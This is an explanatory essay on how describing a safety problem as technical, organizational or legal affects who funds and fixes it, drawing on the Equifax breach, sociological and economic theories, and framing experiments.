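# How classifying a safety problem as technical, organizational or legal shapes who funds and solves it

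## What it means to call a safety problem technical, organizational or legal

A safety problem is a way that a system, such as a chemical plant, a credit database or an AI model, can harm people. Those who respond to one usually start by classifying it. An engineer may describe a flaw in the system, an accident investigator a fault in the organization that runs it, and a legislator a gap in the law. Funders and researchers divide their work along similar lines. In AI safety, many of them separate technical AI safety (research on making AI models behave as intended and testing whether they do) from AI governance (work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use AI). These classifications may lead funders and experts to favor one kind of remedy, or they may only reflect decisions that people had already made.

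The 2017 data breach at Equifax, one of the three large US credit reporting companies, is a useful first case because investigators documented it at length and did not all describe it the same way.

### The Equifax breach

Equifax collects records of people's debts, payments and employment and sells reports on them. On March 8, 2017, a US government team that tracks software weaknesses warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications. The flaw let outsiders run commands on a machine that used Struts. Equifax ran the flawed version on its dispute portal, the website where people contest errors in their credit reports. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems on March 10, found the portal and confirmed that they could run commands on it, but took no data at that point.

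Equifax had meanwhile tried to fix the flaw. Its security team emailed more than 400 employees, according to guidance for other businesses from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that later brought a complaint against the company. The team told those responsible for the software to install the free corrected version within 48 hours. The mailing list was out of date, and the message never reached the person who looked after that part of the portal. A week after the warning, the team scanned the network for remaining copies of the flawed software, but the scan missed the portal.

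On May 13 attackers entered through it. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to reach 48 unrelated databases beyond the three connected with the portal. They ran about 9,000 queries and carried the results out in small pieces over encrypted connections. Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but the digital certificate it needed, a kind of electronic credential, had expired, so traffic passed through uninspected. On July 29, after the attack had lasted about 76 days, an administrator installed a new certificate, and inspection resumed and revealed signs of an intrusion.

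The official accounts agree on the sequence of events but differ on some details. GAO reported that the certificate expired about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee (2018), in *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, put the lapse at 19 months. GAO counted at least 145.5 million affected people in the United States, and the committee counted 148 million. GAO relied on documents and interviews from Equifax and its consultant and did not check the company's security controls itself.

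In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and 50 states and territories. Of that, $300 million would go to a fund for consumers, $175 million to the states and territories, and $100 million to the CFPB in civil penalties (FTC, 2019). If the consumer fund ran short, Equifax would add up to $125 million, for a maximum of $700 million.

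### One breach, three descriptions

A *technical problem* is one that people try to solve through a system's design or testing, the training of an AI model, or a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Described as a technical problem, the Equifax breach came from a known flaw on a poorly protected network. Equifax had not divided the network into separate compartments, so attackers who compromised one server could reach the rest, and it had stored passwords in plain text. Kabanov and Madnick (2021), in *Applying the Lessons from the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident*, also found no sign of a web application firewall, a filter that can block malicious requests before they reach the software. The other two big credit reporting companies had firewalls set to block this attack.

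If the Equifax breach is classified as a technical problem, the remedy is better engineering. In *Prepared Testimony of Richard F. Smith*, Smith (2017), who had stepped down as chief executive the week before, listed some of this work for the Senate Banking Committee: improved scanning and patching, more barriers between internet-facing systems and databases, new firewalls and fuller logging. Equifax pays for the work from its technology budget, and security engineers, software vendors and forensic consultants do it. When it announced the settlement, Equifax (2019) put the cost of its technology and security program at $1.25 billion. That figure is an upper limit on the cost of the technical response because Equifax did not separate repairs to the weaknesses behind the breach from modernization it would have paid for anyway.

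Nobody installed the free patch for more than four months, and the reasons lie mostly outside the software. Equifax required staff to patch critical flaws within 48 hours, but nobody checked whether they had. The outside firm that operated the portal had six months to patch under its contract, according to a complaint by the State of Indiana on which Kabanov and Madnick drew. An internal audit had criticized the patching process in October 2015. Management promised to fix it by the end of 2016 but missed the date, and the auditors did not follow up. The chief security officer reported to the chief legal officer and was often left out of the chief executive's quarterly leadership meetings, which the head of information technology always attended. A commentator at SANS, a security training organization, traced that arrangement to a personality conflict ten years earlier and called the breach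 a "people / structure issue".

All of that makes the breach an *organizational problem*, meaning that people look for the remedy in staffing, procedures, incentives, authority or culture. The House committee's Republican staff leaned toward this view when they found no clear lines of authority in how Equifax managed information technology, though they also faulted its antiquated systems. The remedy here is to change who reports to whom, who checks the work and what executives earn bonuses for. After the breach, Equifax created the position of chief information security officer, reporting directly to the chief executive, and the chief executive, chief information officer and chief security officer all left. The company funds such changes too, mostly through salaries and management time. Directors, managers, internal auditors and perhaps management consultants do the work. The cost is hard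 to see from outside because the 2019 announcement gives figures for the technology program and the settlement but not for the reorganization.

A *legal problem* is one that people try to remedy through duties, liability, enforcement or rights. Either a company has broken existing law or the law itself falls short, and Equifax is an example of both. The FTC alleged that Equifax had violated a federal rule requiring financial institutions to run a comprehensive security program. It also alleged that Equifax had violated the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, having promised "reasonable physical, technical and procedural safeguards" in its privacy policy. The law also had gaps. The FTC could not examine credit reporting companies in advance for compliance with the FTC Act, and typically had to wait for an incident. The CFPB could examine the larger ones but had no authority over the security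 rule. The FTC could not seek civil penalties in a case like this one, and no comprehensive federal law specified when companies had to notify the victims of a breach.

Lawyers, regulators and courts enforce the law, and legislators fill gaps in it. Equifax valued its whole legal resolution at $671 million. Of that, $290.5 million went directly to state and federal agencies. The remaining $380.5 million went into the class action fund, which Equifax later said would also cover the fees of the consumers' lawyers. Under new legislation, every company that holds personal data would have to pay to comply, and taxpayers would pay for any additional supervision.

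Equifax pays for most of the response under each description, but the money goes to different people. The technical and legal bills are of the same order of magnitude, so it is hard to dismiss either description as a formality.

### Why the classes overlap

These definitions sort problems by the remedy people look for, which the cause of a failure does not determine. An investigator could reasonably file Equifax's expired certificate under any of the three headings. The company tracked several hundred certificates by hand, which is an organizational weakness. It had begun to install software that would renew them automatically, which is a technical remedy, but management did not give the installation priority, and it was unfinished when the attack began. The FTC then listed the expired certificate among the failures that contributed to violations of law.

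Remedies also mix these categories. The settlement is a legal instrument, but it requires Equifax to manage patches and guard against network intrusions, put a named employee in charge of security, obtain a yearly certification from its board, and submit to an outside assessment every two years. The statute behind the federal security rule already refers to "administrative, technical, and physical safeguards". *Classification* here therefore means that a funder, investigator, researcher or lawmaker describes a problem as *mainly* technical, organizational or legal.

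Some researchers decline to choose one category and take a *sociotechnical approach*, which treats safety as a property of a system together with the people and institutions around it. Kabanov and Madnick's study comes close to this. They adapted a method from the analysis of industrial accidents and identified 19 controls that failed, on four levels: the intrusion detection process, the technology and security teams, management and the board, and the outside bodies with power over the company, including regulators and the payment card industry. They complain that most analyses of cyberattacks stop at a single cause, such as a late patch, and make the failure look like one person's mistake. Their account depends on congressional reports and on Indiana's complaint, which is one side's case in a lawsuit, and hindsight makes it easy to find controls that might have helped. A funder with a limited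 budget would also still have to decide which of the 19 to work on, and therefore which kind of problem to emphasize.

A classification can be accurate and still favor somebody. Smith told the Senate that the breach came from "both human error and technology failures", which was true, since people failed to act on the warning and the scanner missed the flaw. But this description placed the failure among staff and machines rather than with the board and the executives who had set the priorities, although Smith accepted ultimate responsibility as chief executive. Kabanov and Madnick faulted the design of the alert procedure more than the people who slipped. They thought it was unrealistic to rely on managers to match each warning to the software their teams used. Smith's explanation suggests retraining or replacing a few people, while theirs suggests creating a new procedure and asking who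 approved the old one.

Congress offers a clearer case, because two groups there worked from one investigation of the Equifax breach and did not need to dispute what had happened on the network. On December 10, 2018, the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee published a report with findings on management structure and outdated systems. The same day, House Oversight Committee Democrats (2018), in *Top Dems Release New Staff Report on Equifax Breach*, issued a rival report that asked for a national notification law, stronger FTC penalties and security standards for federal contractors. The reports differed only in degree, since the Republicans also made seven recommendations, some of them for Congress. But the Democrats objected that the Republican report repeated known facts about the company's weaknesses and left out their proposals for reform.

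### What a classification might cause

Equifax's spending is one company's response to one emergency. The broader question is whether classifications shape the supply of people and money for a whole field, and four outcomes allow some measurement of that:

- grants, which governments and foundations give without expecting a financial return;
- venture investment, which buys shares in young companies that investors hope will grow;
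- hiring, meaning the posts that employers open and the people they choose for them;
- academic attention, meaning what researchers study and publish on.

The four may respond differently. An investor, for instance, unlike a foundation, needs a company with something to sell.

If problems that people call technical attract more engineers and more money for engineering, there are three possible explanations. First, the classification may influence where resources go, because a funder who hears "software flaw" looks for programmers and one who hears "weak oversight" looks for lawyers. Sociologists have a related idea, *problem ownership*, which is a group's recognized authority to define a public problem and say what should be done about it. Second, the resources may influence the classification, which is *reverse causation*. A laboratory full of programmers, or a fund reserved for software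 research, gives people a reason to describe their problem as a software flaw. Third, the nature of the problem may influence both. When a free patch exists, people will naturally speak of a patching problem and pay someone to install the patch, whether or not the word "technical" influences them.

An experiment can isolate the effect of the description. Researchers give two groups the same facts about a failure, describe it to one group as a software flaw and to the other as a management failure, and ask each to divide a budget. If participants are assigned at random and the sample is large enough, a difference between the groups' budgets probably comes from the description rather than chance. However, the budget is imaginary, so participants lose nothing by spending it badly. Records from a real funder that reclassified the same problems would be stronger evidence about funding, provided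 nothing else changed at the same time.

Checking for reverse causation, in which funding shapes the classification, requires looking at both the order of events and the content of the work. If a new fund opens and researchers then describe much the same projects in its vocabulary, the money came before the label. If the projects themselves change, the fund has redirected research, and the category it uses may be part of the reason. Dates alone can mislead because researchers may relabel their work before an expected fund opens.

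The third explanation is the hardest to rule out. Doing so requires comparing problems that have different labels but are alike in whatever makes a remedy practical, such as whether a fix exists, whether one company controls the system and whether victims can prove harm in court. If such problems attract similar resources, the labels matter little. But nobody has a complete list of the relevant features, and the people who assign the labels may know things about a problem that are missing from the data. The explanations can also operate together. A grant program for technical work trains specialists, who later describe the next failure in technical terms. A study that covers only one round of this cycle could mistake an effect for a cause.

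The Equifax breach doesn't show which explanation is right, because it drew all three descriptions and all three kinds of response, and there is no otherwise similar breach with only one label to compare it with. Some details count against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which people classify a problem and then bring in the matching experts. On August 2, 2017, four days after the discovery, the company retained a law firm to guide the investigation, engaged the forensic firm Mandiant through its lawyers, and contacted the FBI. Smith attributed these steps to the company's standing incident procedures, and nobody yet knew how much the attackers had taken. The largest recruitment in Smith's testimony, which increased the number of customer service representatives for consumers from about 500 to more than 2,500, was a response to the volume of calls and had little to do with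 the cause of the breach.

Members of Congress also had preferred remedies early on. At a hearing on October 3, 2017, less than four weeks after Equifax announced the breach, the Republican chairman of the subcommittee, Bob Latta, called it "a very human error" and pointed out that existing laws already required companies to protect consumer data. The Democrat Jan Schakowsky asked what Congress had failed to do. Freking (2017), in *Lawmakers grill former Equifax chairman over data breach*, reported that Democrats already favored new data security legislation, while Republicans, who had spent the year rolling back business regulation, discouraged expectations of any. Fourteen months later, after an investigation that covered more than 122,000 pages of documents, the two staff reports differed in much the same way. Views about the remedy seem to have come before the investigation and shaped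 how the reports described the problem, although this is not reverse causation in the strict sense because no grant or pool of specialists was involved.

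## Theories of how a classification attracts money and experts

When members of Congress disagreed about Equifax, they were also disagreeing about who should deal with the next breach. Sociologists have tried to explain how one group wins such a dispute, while engineers and economists have asked which remedies deserve the money. Few of them wrote about grants directly, so conclusions about funding mostly have to be inferred from their work.

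### Problem ownership and professional rivalry

A drunk-driving crash usually has several causes, such as the driver's drinking, a car that protected people poorly, a badly lit road, or the lack of a bus home from the bar. In *The culture of public problems*, Gusfield (1981) asked how Americans came to treat such crashes as mainly the driver's fault. He distinguished causal responsibility, a belief about what produced a problem, from political responsibility, the obligation of some person or office to do something about it. The two can fall on different parties. Carmakers don't cause people to drink, but a legislature can still require them to build cars in which people survive a drunk driver's mistake. A group owns the problem when others accept its claims about both kinds of responsibility.

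Gusfield studied ownership by analyzing the metaphors and rhetoric of auto safety research and comparing the public ceremony around drunk driving with the daily work of the people who handled it. If he is right, money should go to the owners and the remedies they administer. Where police and courts own drunk driving, legislatures would pay for patrols and prosecutions, and vehicle engineers would receive little even if better cars would save more lives. But an interpretation of how people talked about one problem can't establish where the money went, or rule out that the owners gained their authority because they already had a budget.

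Control of a problem can also pass from one group to another. In *The System of Professions*, Abbott (1988) compared professions in England, France and the United States over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, treating them as a single system in which they compete for jurisdiction, or control over an area of work. In his account, professional work has three parts. Diagnosis places a case in a category the profession knows, treatment is the remedy for that category, and inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection isn't obvious. Calling a safety problem technical, organizational or legal is a diagnosis in this sense, and people who accept the diagnosis are likely to accept the treatment and whoever supplies it.

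Abstract knowledge helps a profession expand because a general theory lets its members describe an unfamiliar problem as a case of something they already treat. Abbott's theory therefore suggests that jobs and grants go to the field with the most widely applicable method. They may also go to whichever field takes work that nobody else wants. A review essay on Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, gives the example of information schools, which began to teach "user experience design" after computer scientists had ignored it. The reviewer doubted that anyone could forecast much with the full theory, which has too many dimensions and variables. Chance also matters, as when an old personality conflict apparently led Equifax to put its security chief under the legal department.

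### How scientists describe their own field

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, examined what scientists tell the public when they want money, authority or freedom from control. He used the term boundary-work for how they select features of science that set it apart from a rival activity. His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist at the Royal Institution when Victorian scientists in Britain had few paid posts and poor facilities. Tyndall presented science as practical and empirical when competing with the clergy, but as theoretical and worth having even if it was never useful when competing with engineers and mechanics. The engineers and mechanics had a good claim to have built the railways and telegraphs without much help from scientists. Tyndall also had a financial reason to defend research without practical use, since the prime minister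 William Gladstone often argued that industrialists could pay for research that would make them a profit.

Gieryn doesn't accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science really is both practical and theoretical. The same ambiguity helped the US National Academy of Sciences in 1982, when Reagan administration officials wanted to restrict scientific publication to reduce the leakage of technology to the Soviet Union. An academy panel argued that university research was basic science and accounted for very little of the leakage. It also argued that the country's technological leadership depended on this research, and hinted that the government was underfunding it.

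Safety researchers can also choose how to classify a problem. By Gieryn's reasoning, we would expect them to call it technical when a funder is offering research money, and organizational or legal when someone is assigning blame. An AI company's engineers might accurately describe misuse of their model as an open research question in a grant proposal and as a police matter at a hearing.

The effect of boundary-work is less certain. By 1914 British public spending on civil scientific research had reached £2 million, an unprecedented 3.6% of civil expenditure, and Gieryn thinks Tyndall's rhetoric helped. But Tyndall had died two decades earlier, and much else had changed. He lost a more direct contest with engineers. From 1866 he advised the Board of Trade on lighting Britain's lighthouses and pressed for more fundamental research, but the Board preferred its engineers, who already held high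 positions, and he resigned in protest in 1882. That result fits Gusfield's idea of ownership better than the idea that a good description wins.

Gieryn's third case comes closest to showing an effect on hiring. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh argued that phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, was not science. Its leading advocate there, George Combe, failed to obtain the university's chair of logic, and phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts. The anatomists' label may have caused both exclusions. But phrenology was also wrong, and one critic had run experiments that contradicted it, so Combe might have lost the chair even without the label.

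### The technological fix and the abstraction traps

The best-known defense of deliberately describing a problem as technical came from Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear energy laboratory. Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that social problems are hard because solving them requires persuading many individuals to change their behavior, whereas a technical problem requires far fewer decisions. He wrote that organizing the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. He therefore looked for "Quick Technological Fixes", inventions that would remove a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or would at least make it easier to solve.

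One of his examples was contraception. The pill requires a decision every day and an intrauterine device only one, so the device works for people whose motivation comes and goes. On drunk driving, he reached a very different conclusion from the one Gusfield found in public debate. He wrote that people who insist on driving drunk should be given cars that prevent injuries even in a severe accident. He credited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader with observing that safer cars would cut deaths faster, and probably more surely, than campaigns to improve driving.

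Weinberg conceded to his critics that technological fixes tend to be incomplete, that they can replace one social problem with another, and that putting one into effect takes social action. In his view, technology would "never replace social engineering", but it would buy time. He was too optimistic about his own field, expecting huge nuclear-powered desalination plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. Desalination has spread, but reactors power very little of it. His argument still implies that money will go to inventions that reduce the number of people who have to cooperate.

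More recent critics think that this preference makes engineers overlook the people who remain. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, discussed machine learning researchers who try to build fair algorithms. Computer scientists work by abstraction, which means treating a system as a box with defined inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst and colleagues identified five "abstraction traps" that result, and illustrated them mainly with software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date:

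- The framing trap is to model only part of the system. Designers may guarantee a limit on racial disparity if judges apply the software's thresholds, but judges follow its advice inconsistently, and the guarantee can then fail.
- The portability trap is to reuse a tool in a setting with different needs, for instance by moving it from hiring to criminal justice, or even from one court to another.
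- The formalism trap is to replace a contested idea such as fairness with a formula. In law, whether a dismissal is discriminatory depends on the employer's reason, and two dismissals with the same outcome can differ.
- The ripple effect trap is to ignore how people change in response to the tool. Judges may give more weight to dangerousness at sentencing because the software puts a number on it.
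- The solutionism trap is to assume that the best remedy must involve technology.

If funders share these habits, classifying a problem as technical will bring much more money for work on the algorithm than for studying the judge. The paper gives reasons to expect researchers to favor the algorithm, since computer scientists prize code that others can reuse and academics need new algorithms to publish. But it is a critique of method and contains no funding data.

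*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to AI safety. It argues that several branches of AI research gain legitimacy and authority over public problems by presenting those problems as technically tractable, which is close to Abbott's point about abstraction. Four of the same researchers cautioned against taking the branches' names too seriously in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that people across the field broadly agree that AI systems should be both safe and fair, and that the branches differ mainly in which abstractions they take for granted. A funder that looks only for the word "safety" in a proposal would miss most of that difference.

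### Best efforts and weakest efforts

Whatever a problem is called, economists can ask whose effort determines the result. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that the amount of a public good, such as a flood defense, can depend on the sum of people's contributions, the smallest contribution or the largest. The smallest decides the amount when each person looks after one link of a chain, and the largest does when a community needs a single prize that anyone might win. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied this to computer systems, which he compared to a city's defenses. The strength of a wall may depend on the builders' total effort or on its lowest point, and if the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

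In Varian's model, each party chooses an effort x, at a cost of c per unit, and gains v if the system works. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the parties' efforts. P rises with F, but each extra unit of F adds less than the one before. A party's expected payoff is P(F)v − cx, so it adds effort until another unit would bring it no more than c, without considering what the others gain.

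When the outcome depends on either the best single effort or the sum of all efforts, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does any work. The others rely on it, and the total effort is too low.

As an invented example, suppose that F units of effort prevent a failure with probability P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), that each unit costs $1 million, and that ten companies would each lose $2 million in a failure. A decision-maker stops adding effort when the probability of failure has fallen to the cost of one unit divided by the losses it cares about. A company acting for itself stops at a 50% chance of failure. Someone acting for all ten, with $20 million at stake, would stop at 5%, after spending about $3 million. No single company would spend that much, but a central funder could give the whole sum to one capable laboratory, and the other nine companies would not have to do anything.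 A research grant therefore suits a best-effort problem. Varian considered fines and liability, and the extension to grants is an inference. It also assumes that the funder can tell who is capable. If any of several laboratories might make the discovery, paying more than one may be sensible.

Now suppose that the chance of failure depends only on the company that makes the least effort. Nine companies can improve their security for $0.5 million per unit, but the tenth has old equipment and pays $1.5 million. The tenth stops when the chance of failure falls to 1.5/2, or 75%, and the others gain nothing by doing more. One more unit of effort from all ten costs $6 million, so the best stopping point for the group is a 6/20, or 30%, chance of failure. A grant to an excellent laboratory doesn't help, because the tenth company still has old equipment.

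Varian shows that strict liability, under which one party pays whenever the system fails, does not work in general either, because a company that expects full compensation has no reason to look after its own part of the system. A negligence rule does better. A court sets a standard of care, and a company that falls below it pays for the others' losses. In the example, all ten companies would then meet the standard. Nine would each be about $440,000 better off, and the tenth would be about $470,000 worse off. The group would gain overall, but the tenth company would have a good reason to lobby against the rule, whereas a research grant creates no such opponent.

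Types of problem match types of remedy less closely than this suggests. If all the companies had the same costs and benefits, voluntary effort could reach the right level in the weakest-effort case. A funder that could identify the tenth company might buy it new equipment. Varian notes that a negligence rule also works when total effort matters, so his model gives a stronger argument for rules in weakest-effort cases than against them elsewhere.

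One safety problem can involve both cases. Writing the Apache Struts patch was a best-effort task, because a few programmers could do it for the whole world. But Equifax had to install the patch on every exposed machine, because attackers needed to find only one that the company had missed. According to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics*, researchers started to realize around 2000 that many security failures came from wrong incentives more than from technical errors.

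### Better fixes or wider adoption

A simpler calculation can help divide a budget between inventing fixes and getting people to use them. Suppose a fix exists with probability p and, if it exists, a person or company adopts it with probability a. The chance of protection is then pa, and exposure, the chance of remaining unprotected, is 1 − pa. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Case | p | a | Exposure |
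|---|---|---|---|
| Good fix, poor adoption | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| After more research | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| After more adoption | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| Poor fix, good adoption | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| After more research | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| After more adoption | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

Raising p by 0.1 cuts exposure by 0.1 × a, and raising a by 0.1 cuts it by 0.1 × p. For steps of equal size and cost, raising the lower number therefore cuts exposure more. In the first case adoption is lower, so raising it helps more, and research alone could never bring exposure below 0.50. In the second case the effectiveness of the fix is lower, so improving the fix helps more.

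A step in adoption and a step in research rarely cost the same. Adoption is still the better buy if its step costs less than p/a times as much as the research step. With p = 0.9 and a = 0.5, that ratio is 1.8. If the research step costs $10 million and the adoption step costs $20 million, research is the better buy, because it gives a reduction of 0.05 per $10 million, compared with 0.045 for adoption. With p = 0.3 and a = 0.8, the ratio is 0.375, so the adoption step would have to cost less than $3.75 million to be the better buy.

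Engineers can often change both p and a, although the example treats them as separate. A fix that installs itself might work slightly less often but reach many more people. With p and a both at 0.8, exposure falls to 0.36, lower than in any other case in the table. Weinberg made this kind of argument for preferring the intrauterine device to the pill, and the software Equifax was installing to renew its certificates automatically is this kind of fix. A funder who classifies low adoption as organizational and therefore ignores engineers would miss these options.

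The formula is too optimistic when one holdout endangers everyone. If ten companies each adopt a fix independently with probability 0.5, all ten adopt it about once in a thousand times. If the probability is 0.95, exposure is still about 0.46 when p = 0.9. In such cases, a rule that binds every company is much more useful than a campaign that persuades most of them. The formula also fails when people adopt a fix selectively. If judges override a risk score mainly for one group of defendants, its fairness guarantee may be worthless no matter how often they follow the score overall.

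### Choosing the work first and naming the problem later

Classification can also follow funding. A funder may prefer technical work for reasons unrelated to how the problem was described, and call the problem technical once the money is committed. Three such reasons are plausible. The results of technical work are often measurable, so a program officer can report that a model's error rate fell, while a change in a company's culture is hard to put in a report. A laboratory can do technical work without the consent of regulators, managers or competitors. Technical work is also politically safe, since few people object to a research grant, while a binding rule leaves some companies worse off.

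Weinberg's essay is good evidence for this account, although he meant it as an argument for technology. He doubted that people would have worried nearly as much about a future energy shortage if nuclear energy had not been available as a neat solution. Weinberg, who ran one of the great federal laboratories, also observed that the resources most readily available to the government, such as those laboratories, were set up for technology. He urged the government to turn them, along with hardware contractors and engineering schools, toward social problems. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, notes that Weinberg also popularized the term "big science" when writing about national goals and the competitive funding environment. In a lecture version of the essay, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg said that the government had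 to decide that a problem was both worth solving and solvable before launching a large research effort. This test is sensible, but it favors problems that existing laboratories already know how to solve.

Selbst and colleagues describe the same thing on a smaller scale. They borrow the phrase "closure by redefinition of the problem" from sociologists of technology for cases in which people redefine a problem to fit a solution they already have or can easily make. For example, researchers who can optimize a formula come to treat fairness as a formula, and then consider the problem solved.

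Whatever the motive, a funder can still be right to pay for technical work, since the calculation with p and a supports doing so if the work is cheap and the available fix is poor. Classifications also still matter under this account, because a name chosen to justify one grant can decide who is eligible for the next. The account's main weakness is that it can explain almost any technical grant, since almost any such grant looks measurable, separable or safe in retrospect. Like the sociological and economic theories, it needs predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

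### Predictions that the data could refute

- If ownership and jurisdiction direct money, a funder that reclassifies a problem from technical to legal should soon be paying different people, with more lawyers and fewer engineers among them. If the same recipients continue the same work under new titles, this prediction is wrong.
- If money comes first, technical descriptions should multiply only once a technical fund is open or expected. A long rise before that would count against this.
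- If researchers do boundary-work, the same group should describe the same problem differently to a grant committee and to an inquiry into liability. Matching descriptions would refute that.
- If funders follow the economics, best-effort problems should attract research grants and weakest-effort problems should attract binding rules, even when both carry the label "technical". If the label predicts the spending and the type of effort doesn't, Varian's model may still be good advice, but it is a poor description of what funders do.
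- If the abstraction traps affect budgets, funders who classify a problem as technical should spend far more on building tools than on studying how people use them. Roughly equal spending would be evidence against this.
- If measurability, separability and political safety explain everything, then proposals that are alike on all three should do equally well whatever their label. A remaining advantage for the ones called technical would mean that the name has an effect of its own.

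## Experiments and review studies on how a problem's description changes the choice of remedy

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies only whether a safety problem is called technical, organizational or legal. The closest experiments were about crime, climate policy and news about AI, and most of their participants were students or members of the public. Studies of grant reviewers are more relevant to funding, but most can show only correlations.

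### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two California universities a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime statistics in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, working blind, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, more jails, harsher sentences) and reform (looking for root causes, improving schools or the economy).

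Students who had read about a beast were 18 percentage points more likely to propose enforcement than those who had read about a virus. Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence, and most of the others pointed to the statistics. In a second experiment, with 253 American adults, the two versions differed by a single word and the gap was almost as large. The gap disappeared in a third experiment, where participants only gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a text that contained neither word. The word apparently has to describe the problem to affect which remedy people choose.

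The fourth experiment most closely resembles a research funding decision. Thibodeau and Boroditsky told 178 people that they had the resources to investigate either schools, the economy, the police or the prisons. Of those who had read the beast metaphor, 40% chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read the virus metaphor. In a fifth experiment, the metaphor came at the end of the text and made no detectable difference. A description may therefore work by shaping how people read what follows, although this comparison is between separate samples of under 200 people each.

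Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect again when people chose from a list of five policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, used the same list and added a neutral version of the text, "crime is a problem". They also wrote a version without other phrases that might support either metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". They ran four experiments, one on 253 Dutch adults and three on 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. The first three were too small to detect a small effect, but the fourth had about an 80% chance of detecting one.

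Steen and colleagues found that people moved toward enforcement after reading about crime, whatever the wording. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. This evidence is weaker than it looks because everyone read a text about crime, so there was no randomized comparison, and the earlier question was about large US cities while the later one was about Addison.

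Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs, had changed, since people rated it closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. Once they recoded it, the largest of the Steen experiments showed a gap of about five points in the expected direction. Under the old coding, the same data combined with a new experiment of their own showed a gap in the opposite direction. This result is not very reassuring because it depends on how one ambiguous answer is coded, especially since the coding changed after someone else had reported a null result. Their other new experiment is better evidence because it offered only two options, street patrols and education reform.

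| Experiment | Participants | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, open answers | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, first choice of five (old coding) | 1,026, a third of them in the neutral group | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, choice of two | 521 | 61% | 53% |

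The gap in the last row is statistically significant but small (Cohen's w = 0.09, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small). In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that the metaphor made more difference than party affiliation, but by 2015 the gap between Republicans and Democrats was 22 points, nearly three times the effect of the metaphor.

A German replication was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 students and graduates. They found the effect using a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, after excluding the 26% of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in an online atlas of replications,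 records this study as successful and lists it as the only replication, omitting the Steen experiments.

The effect is probably real but only a few percentage points. It may also be a poor guide to how classifications influence funders, because calling a problem "organizational" conveys something about where the fault lies, while calling crime a "beast" conveys nothing about crime. An accurate classification could therefore change choices much more than these metaphors did, without anyone being biased.

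### Whether one remedy crowds out another

A description can also draw attention to one remedy at the expense of others. Behavioral scientists have debated whether nudges do this. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose as before, such as enrolling households in a renewable energy plan unless they opt out. Critics worried that nudges would weaken support for taxes and regulation. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler objected that the only reference anyone gave for this was an op-ed. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, a co-author of the op-ed, decided to test the claim, as they recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*.

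Six experiments published in 2019 examined how offering a nudge affects support for a carbon tax. In the first, 201 people decided whether to introduce a tax of $40 a ton. Support was 70% when the tax was the only option and 55% when participants could also introduce a green energy nudge. A larger follow-up found drops of about eight points, which were not significant on their own. The third experiment, with 802 people, tested whether participants just disliked adopting two policies at once. Offering the energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but offering a nudge about retirement savings left it at 44%. Across the environmental experiments, the standardized effect was 0.30, which is small to moderate.

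One experiment recruited 641 alumni of a public policy school, of whom 54% had held a position with influence over policy. When they considered the nudge first, 59% supported the carbon tax, compared with 76% when they considered the tax first, which is about the same drop as in a sample of the general public. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 60% after people had considered the nudge, but 72% if they also learned how little the nudge would achieve. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. People may have overestimated the nudge because it requires very little of anyone, which is the attraction Weinberg saw in technological fixes. All of these choices were hypothetical.

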